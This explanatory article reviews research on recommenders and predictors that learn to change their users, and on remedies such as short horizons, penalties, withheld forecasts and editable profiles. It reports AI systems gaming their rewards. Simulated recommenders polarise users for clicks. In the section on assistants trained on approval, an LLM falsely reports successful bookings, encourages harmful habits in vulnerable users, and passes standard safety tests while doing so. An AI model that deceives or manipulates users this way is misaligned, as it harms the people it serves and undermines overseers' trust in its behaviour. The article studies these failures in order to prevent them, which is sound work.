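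Rewarding a predictor for accuracy alone can lead it to steer what it predicts. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a machine built to make accurate forecasts ends up interfering with the world in ways nobody intended, as Sempere (2020) recounts in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*. People act on the machine's forecasts, so "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." Orderly events are also easier to forecast than messy ones, so rewarding accuracy can favour forecasts that make life more predictable.

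Whether training rewards influence over users depends on how it uses the accuracy score. A comment on the forum post *Predictors as Agents* contrasts two methods. One tries many random settings of a model and keeps whichever performs best. If people see the forecasts during the trials, this method will select settings whose forecasts make themselves true. The other method, gradient descent, adjusts the model in small steps to fit outcomes that have already happened, so it needn't favour such forecasts.

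*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (2023) examines the same contrast for an idealised forecaster. If the forecaster optimises both its forecast and the forecast's effect on the world, it may announce something it does not believe, like the forecast of 100 per cent for the documentary. If it optimises only the forecast, as might happen after training on historical data, its forecasts end up coming true, like the stable forecast of 75 per cent. Optimising only the forecast is safer but still allows a good deal of influence.

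### Simulated recommenders that changed their users

Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers tested whether training would produce such strategies. All three used simulated users, so they knew every preference exactly but also had to decide how those preferences would respond.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) started from the difference between learning and steering. They called an incentive hidden if it exists in a problem but the training method does not act on it, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal such incentives.

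In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lost it half a point in the current round and gained it a full point in the next. The researchers rewarded the agent only for the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and were copied. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward for each round was the same as before. A company that runs several versions of a recommender and keeps the winners uses a similar procedure.

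Krueger and colleagues found that an agent can also learn to cooperate without this competition. Agents trained with Q-learning, a simple method that estimates how much each action is worth, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate in rounds that followed cooperation. It therefore credited its current action with a benefit that came from the earlier one.

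The researchers also simulated a news service in which putting an article at the top made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the service typically ended up with only one type of reader. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, so a test on a weak model could miss the problem. The researchers built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so the result is evidence about training methods, not real readers.

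Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that made 30 suggestions in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It trained on five simulated users. The "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side made the simulated users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on studies of social media in which exposure to opposing views had made people more partisan.

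With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half showing them left-wing ones. With right-wing users, it swapped the two kinds of article. The simulated centrist's tastes did not respond to recommendations as the partisan users' did, and the recommender gave that user centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with partisan users not included in its training.

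A recommender could gain clicks by polarising the strong-left user. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average if the user's tastes stayed the same. If the user had reached the 75 per cent limit by halfway, the last 15 articles alone would bring about 11. But a much cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten articles and then stuck with the best source so far, earned similar rewards overall. Training still settled on polarising users every time the researchers repeated it.

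Kasirzadeh and Evans also proposed a definition that engineers could use as a test. By this definition, a recommender exploits its influence if it would ever make a different recommendation than a recommender trained the same way in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. Nobody can create that world with real people, but a company with a good simulation of its users could simulate it.

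Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose choices were more consistent when they had certain tastes, which made them easier to satisfy. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement moved 1,000 users away from their original tastes and clustered them around one of these easier-to-satisfy tastes. A recommender trained only for immediate engagement moved them in the same direction, but less strongly.

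### Assistants trained on approval

Developers can also reward a chatbot for users' approval, such as a thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the model, and the researchers trained it to produce more responses like those rated highly. Each conversation had only one or two exchanges, so the model had no long-term reward to plan for.

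In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded, or discouraged the user from travelling. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful habit, such as drug use, and gave it a good rating if it did. The chatbot learned to encourage such habits within a few rounds of training.

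Few real users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2 per cent would. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would include none with these vulnerable users about 13 per cent of the time, so a check could miss the problem even if every conversation with them went badly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

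The researchers tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. It improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the booking assistant from falsely reporting successful bookings. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

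All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They found the same pattern in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, but these are still far weaker than current assistants. A stronger model might find subtler tactics, or might better recognise that it should not use them. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that used real people. In that study, training on human ratings led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions.

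Simulations can't show how real people would react. The 2026 experiments with biased writing assistants and the fund chatbot show that assistants can influence real people, but the researchers chose the direction of that influence. Neither kind of evidence measures how often training leads commercial products to influence their users.

### Shorter horizons

The simplest way to stop a system from planning to change people is to reward it only for immediate results. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper separates three effects of shortening the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count. One effect is that a system trained over only five steps cannot discover a strategy that takes ten. Another is that the system has less time to make up the reward it loses while influencing someone, so with a horizon of fewer than 17 evenings, the recommender in the true-crime example would keep recommending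 comedies.

But shortening the horizon removes only some kinds of influence and encourages others, because the reward leaves out harm that comes later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust the service less afterwards. A system rewarded for the next click will choose clickbait, while one rewarded over a longer period can learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

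Rewarding only immediate results can fail to make a system short-sighted. In Krueger and colleagues' game, each agent's reward covered a single round, but competition between agents restored the long-term incentive. Similarly, a team that trains its recommender on tonight's clicks but then picks the version with the best monthly figures is in practice optimizing for results over a month.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method they called context swapping. They moved agents between copies of the environment at every step, so an agent that gave up points now would pass the later benefit to a competitor. This nearly eliminated the unwanted cooperation in most versions of the game, although agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time when populations were small and replacement was frequent. The method did not work well in the simulated news service.

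### Estimating and penalising induced changes

Instead of limiting how far ahead a system plans, engineers can estimate how a recommender would change people and count the change against it. In their 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues did this as follows:

1. They collected records of what earlier recommenders had displayed and what users chose.
2. They trained a model to estimate each user's current preferences from that history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so they checked the estimates by using them to predict the user's next choice.
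3. They simulated the new recommender. The model predicted a choice, the researchers added it to the history, and the new recommender responded to the longer history, and so on.
4. They decided which changes in preferences to treat as safe.
5. They trained the recommender to choose items that would suit users with the safe preferences as well as users with the preferences it had produced.

The fourth step involves a judgement about values. Carroll and colleagues used two standards. One was the preferences users started with, which makes any change suspect. The other was the preferences users would have developed if the service had recommended items at random, which the researchers called natural shifts. Ideally they would have used the preferences of someone who could consider everything in the catalogue, but no such person exists.

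The study represents an item and a person's preferences as lists of numbers, *x* and *u*. The person's engagement with the item is *x*·*u*, the sum of the products of matching numbers. At each step *t*, the recommender's reward is

*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ + ν₁(*x*ₜ·*u*₀) + ν₂(*x*ₜ·*n*ₜ),

where *u*ₜ stands for the user's current preferences, *u*₀ for their initial ones and *n*ₜ for the natural ones. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe preferences count, and the researchers weighted all three terms equally. If a recommender turns someone into a fan of material they would not otherwise have liked, the first term rises but the other two fall.

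The table gives each term's total over a simulated history for recommenders trained and evaluated with full knowledge of how preferences changed.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Immediate, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

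A company that looked only at the first column would choose the second recommender, although its selections had negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty corrected this but cut long-term engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but a commercial service would hardly describe a 30 per cent drop that way.

A real company would have to rely on an estimated model of its users. The penalised recommender still did better when the researchers used such a model, but the estimates overstated the performance of the unpenalised recommender, which most needed correcting. They put the sum of its three scores at 7.17, when it was actually 3.36. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and it will handle a new recommender badly if the old records contain nothing like it.

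Random recommendations are a debatable standard too, since a random page also influences what people choose. Another difficulty, raised by Kasirzadeh and Evans, is that someone may become interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the service, and a recommender tied to an old model of their tastes would keep withholding political articles. To avoid this, the service would have to distinguish the changes it caused from those it did not, which is what a holdout is meant to do.

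### Asking first, and scoring withheld forecasts

To keep a forecast from affecting its own score, a service can ask people what they expect to choose or enjoy before showing them the forecast. It then trains the model to match those answers, which the forecast cannot change.

The main burden of such questions is the attention they take. MovieLens members ignored 98.8 per cent of them, and at that rate a service would have to ask more than 830,000 times to collect 10,000 answers. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. Asking about a film could draw attention to it, though probably not much, since appearing in a MovieLens survey raised viewing by 0.2 percentage points at most. A more serious weakness is that people's expectations can reflect years of earlier recommendations. A system rewarded over many months could still gain by making future answers easier to predict.

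Scoring the model only on withheld forecasts avoids the need for questions. The comment on *Predictors as Agents* mentions a version from Stuart Armstrong's paper *Good and safe uses of AI oracles*, in which nobody sees the predictions during training. A forecast that nobody sees cannot make itself true, so the model gets no reward for steering users. But training a model usually takes far more data than checking one, so the service would have to withhold many more forecasts than it would for a holdout.

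As noted in the comment, a model trained this way ignores the actual effect of its forecasts, so they may be wrong once people see them. A company that needs to plan for tonight's traffic could train a separate model for that and give it no control over what people see.

The protection also depends on which forecasts the service withholds. If it withholds only some of a viewer's recommendations, the recommender could use the others to turn the viewer into a documentary enthusiast, then score well by predicting that the viewer will watch the withheld documentaries. The service can prevent this by withholding all forecasts from some people from the day they join. It must also apply the rule when it decides which model to launch, because managers who choose among models by total viewing will again reward steering.

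Even when it works, this remedy removes a reason to inform people as well as a reason to manipulate them. A model that forecasts unprompted choices well will tend to recommend what people would have found anyway, so a service meant to help people discover new things needs another way to measure discoveries, such as ratings given some weeks later.

### Randomising part of the ranking

If a service fills a few places on the page at random, its engineers can correct the training data so that the model does not overestimate the popularity of items that were displayed prominently. Some suggestions will be worse as a result. On the video app that Zhang and colleagues studied, people watched about 60 per cent less of a video when it appeared at random. If that gap held elsewhere, making one recommendation in 20 random would reduce viewing by about 3 per cent.

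Randomisation can show how strongly each viewer responds to a recommendation, but it does not change what the training rewards. A company can use the results to subtract this effect from its scores or to find the viewers who are easiest to influence. Randomisation therefore works as a remedy only together with a rule about how engineers may use the results.

### Letting people edit their profiles

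Some newer recommenders keep a written description of each person's tastes, which the person can read and change. Someone who notices that the service keeps recommending true crime could write that they want less of it. This gives the service a statement of what the person wants that is not inferred from clicks.

However, the recommender has to respond correctly. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SteerEval*, using profiles that a language model had written from MovieLens users' ratings. They added a request to see more or less of something, such as a genre or films in which a dog dies, then had the system rank 100 films, half of which had that feature. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen film with the feature ranked above a randomly chosen film without it.

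| Ranking method | After asking for more | After asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scores each film | +4.8 points | −2.7 points |
| Similarity between profile and film description | +6.4 points | +4.7 points |

With the similarity method, asking for less of something produced more of it, probably because the method measures how closely two texts match, and a profile containing the words "no horror" still mentions horror. The language model moved films in the right direction, but only slightly. If a film with the unwanted feature had a 50 per cent chance of outranking one without it, the request would reduce that chance to about 47 per cent.

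The study used a small language model without special training for the task, and the researchers wrote the edits themselves, so a commercial system could do better. Zhou and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the approach. But people must notice that something is wrong before they can correct their profiles, and most writers in Williams-Ceci's experiments did not notice the assistant's influence. People also describe their tastes imperfectly, as Ellis and Huang found with lotteries. An editable profile is therefore better as a way to overrule the system than as the main protection against it.

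### Leaving room for people to change

A penalty on every change in preferences would also discourage welcome ones, such as when a viewer comes to love documentaries by watching them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their penalty would count some harmless changes as harmful, because no list of safe changes can be complete.

This objection is strong against penalties but much weaker against remedies that only remove the reward for steering. In a footnote, Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They prefer the first because good arguments and evidence should be able to change people's minds. For example, a model scored on withheld forecasts gains nothing by keeping a viewer's tastes as they were.

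For systems such as tutors and therapy chatbots, though, changing people is the purpose, so somebody must decide which version of the person should judge the result. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one a system shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. After three, the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him. The same ratings could come from someone who hates their first session at the gym and later loves exercise, so ratings alone aren't enough to tell which change is welcome.

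The paper compares eight rules for deciding what a system should aim for.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Their preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the change |
| Their preferences at the start | Can lock people into old views |
| The preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
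| Their preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system unable to do anything useful |
| Their preferences at the next step only | Still permits influence such as clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences they could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

A person's starting preferences may not last even if a system satisfies them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

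The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a system to change someone only if every version of the person, before and after, would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the options that pass, the system should not pick one if another would be better for some version and worse for none. The rule allows growth that a person would welcome both before and after, such as learning a language they already want to speak. It rules out converting Bob, because the original Bob objects. But it would also rule out the gym sessions if the person hated the idea at the start, along with most other changes that people come to value only later.

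Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single correct rule, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. However, a friend who recommends a film usually hears what the other person thought of it and has no stake in how many films they watch. A recommender trained on viewing figures lacks both advantages unless its designers provide them.
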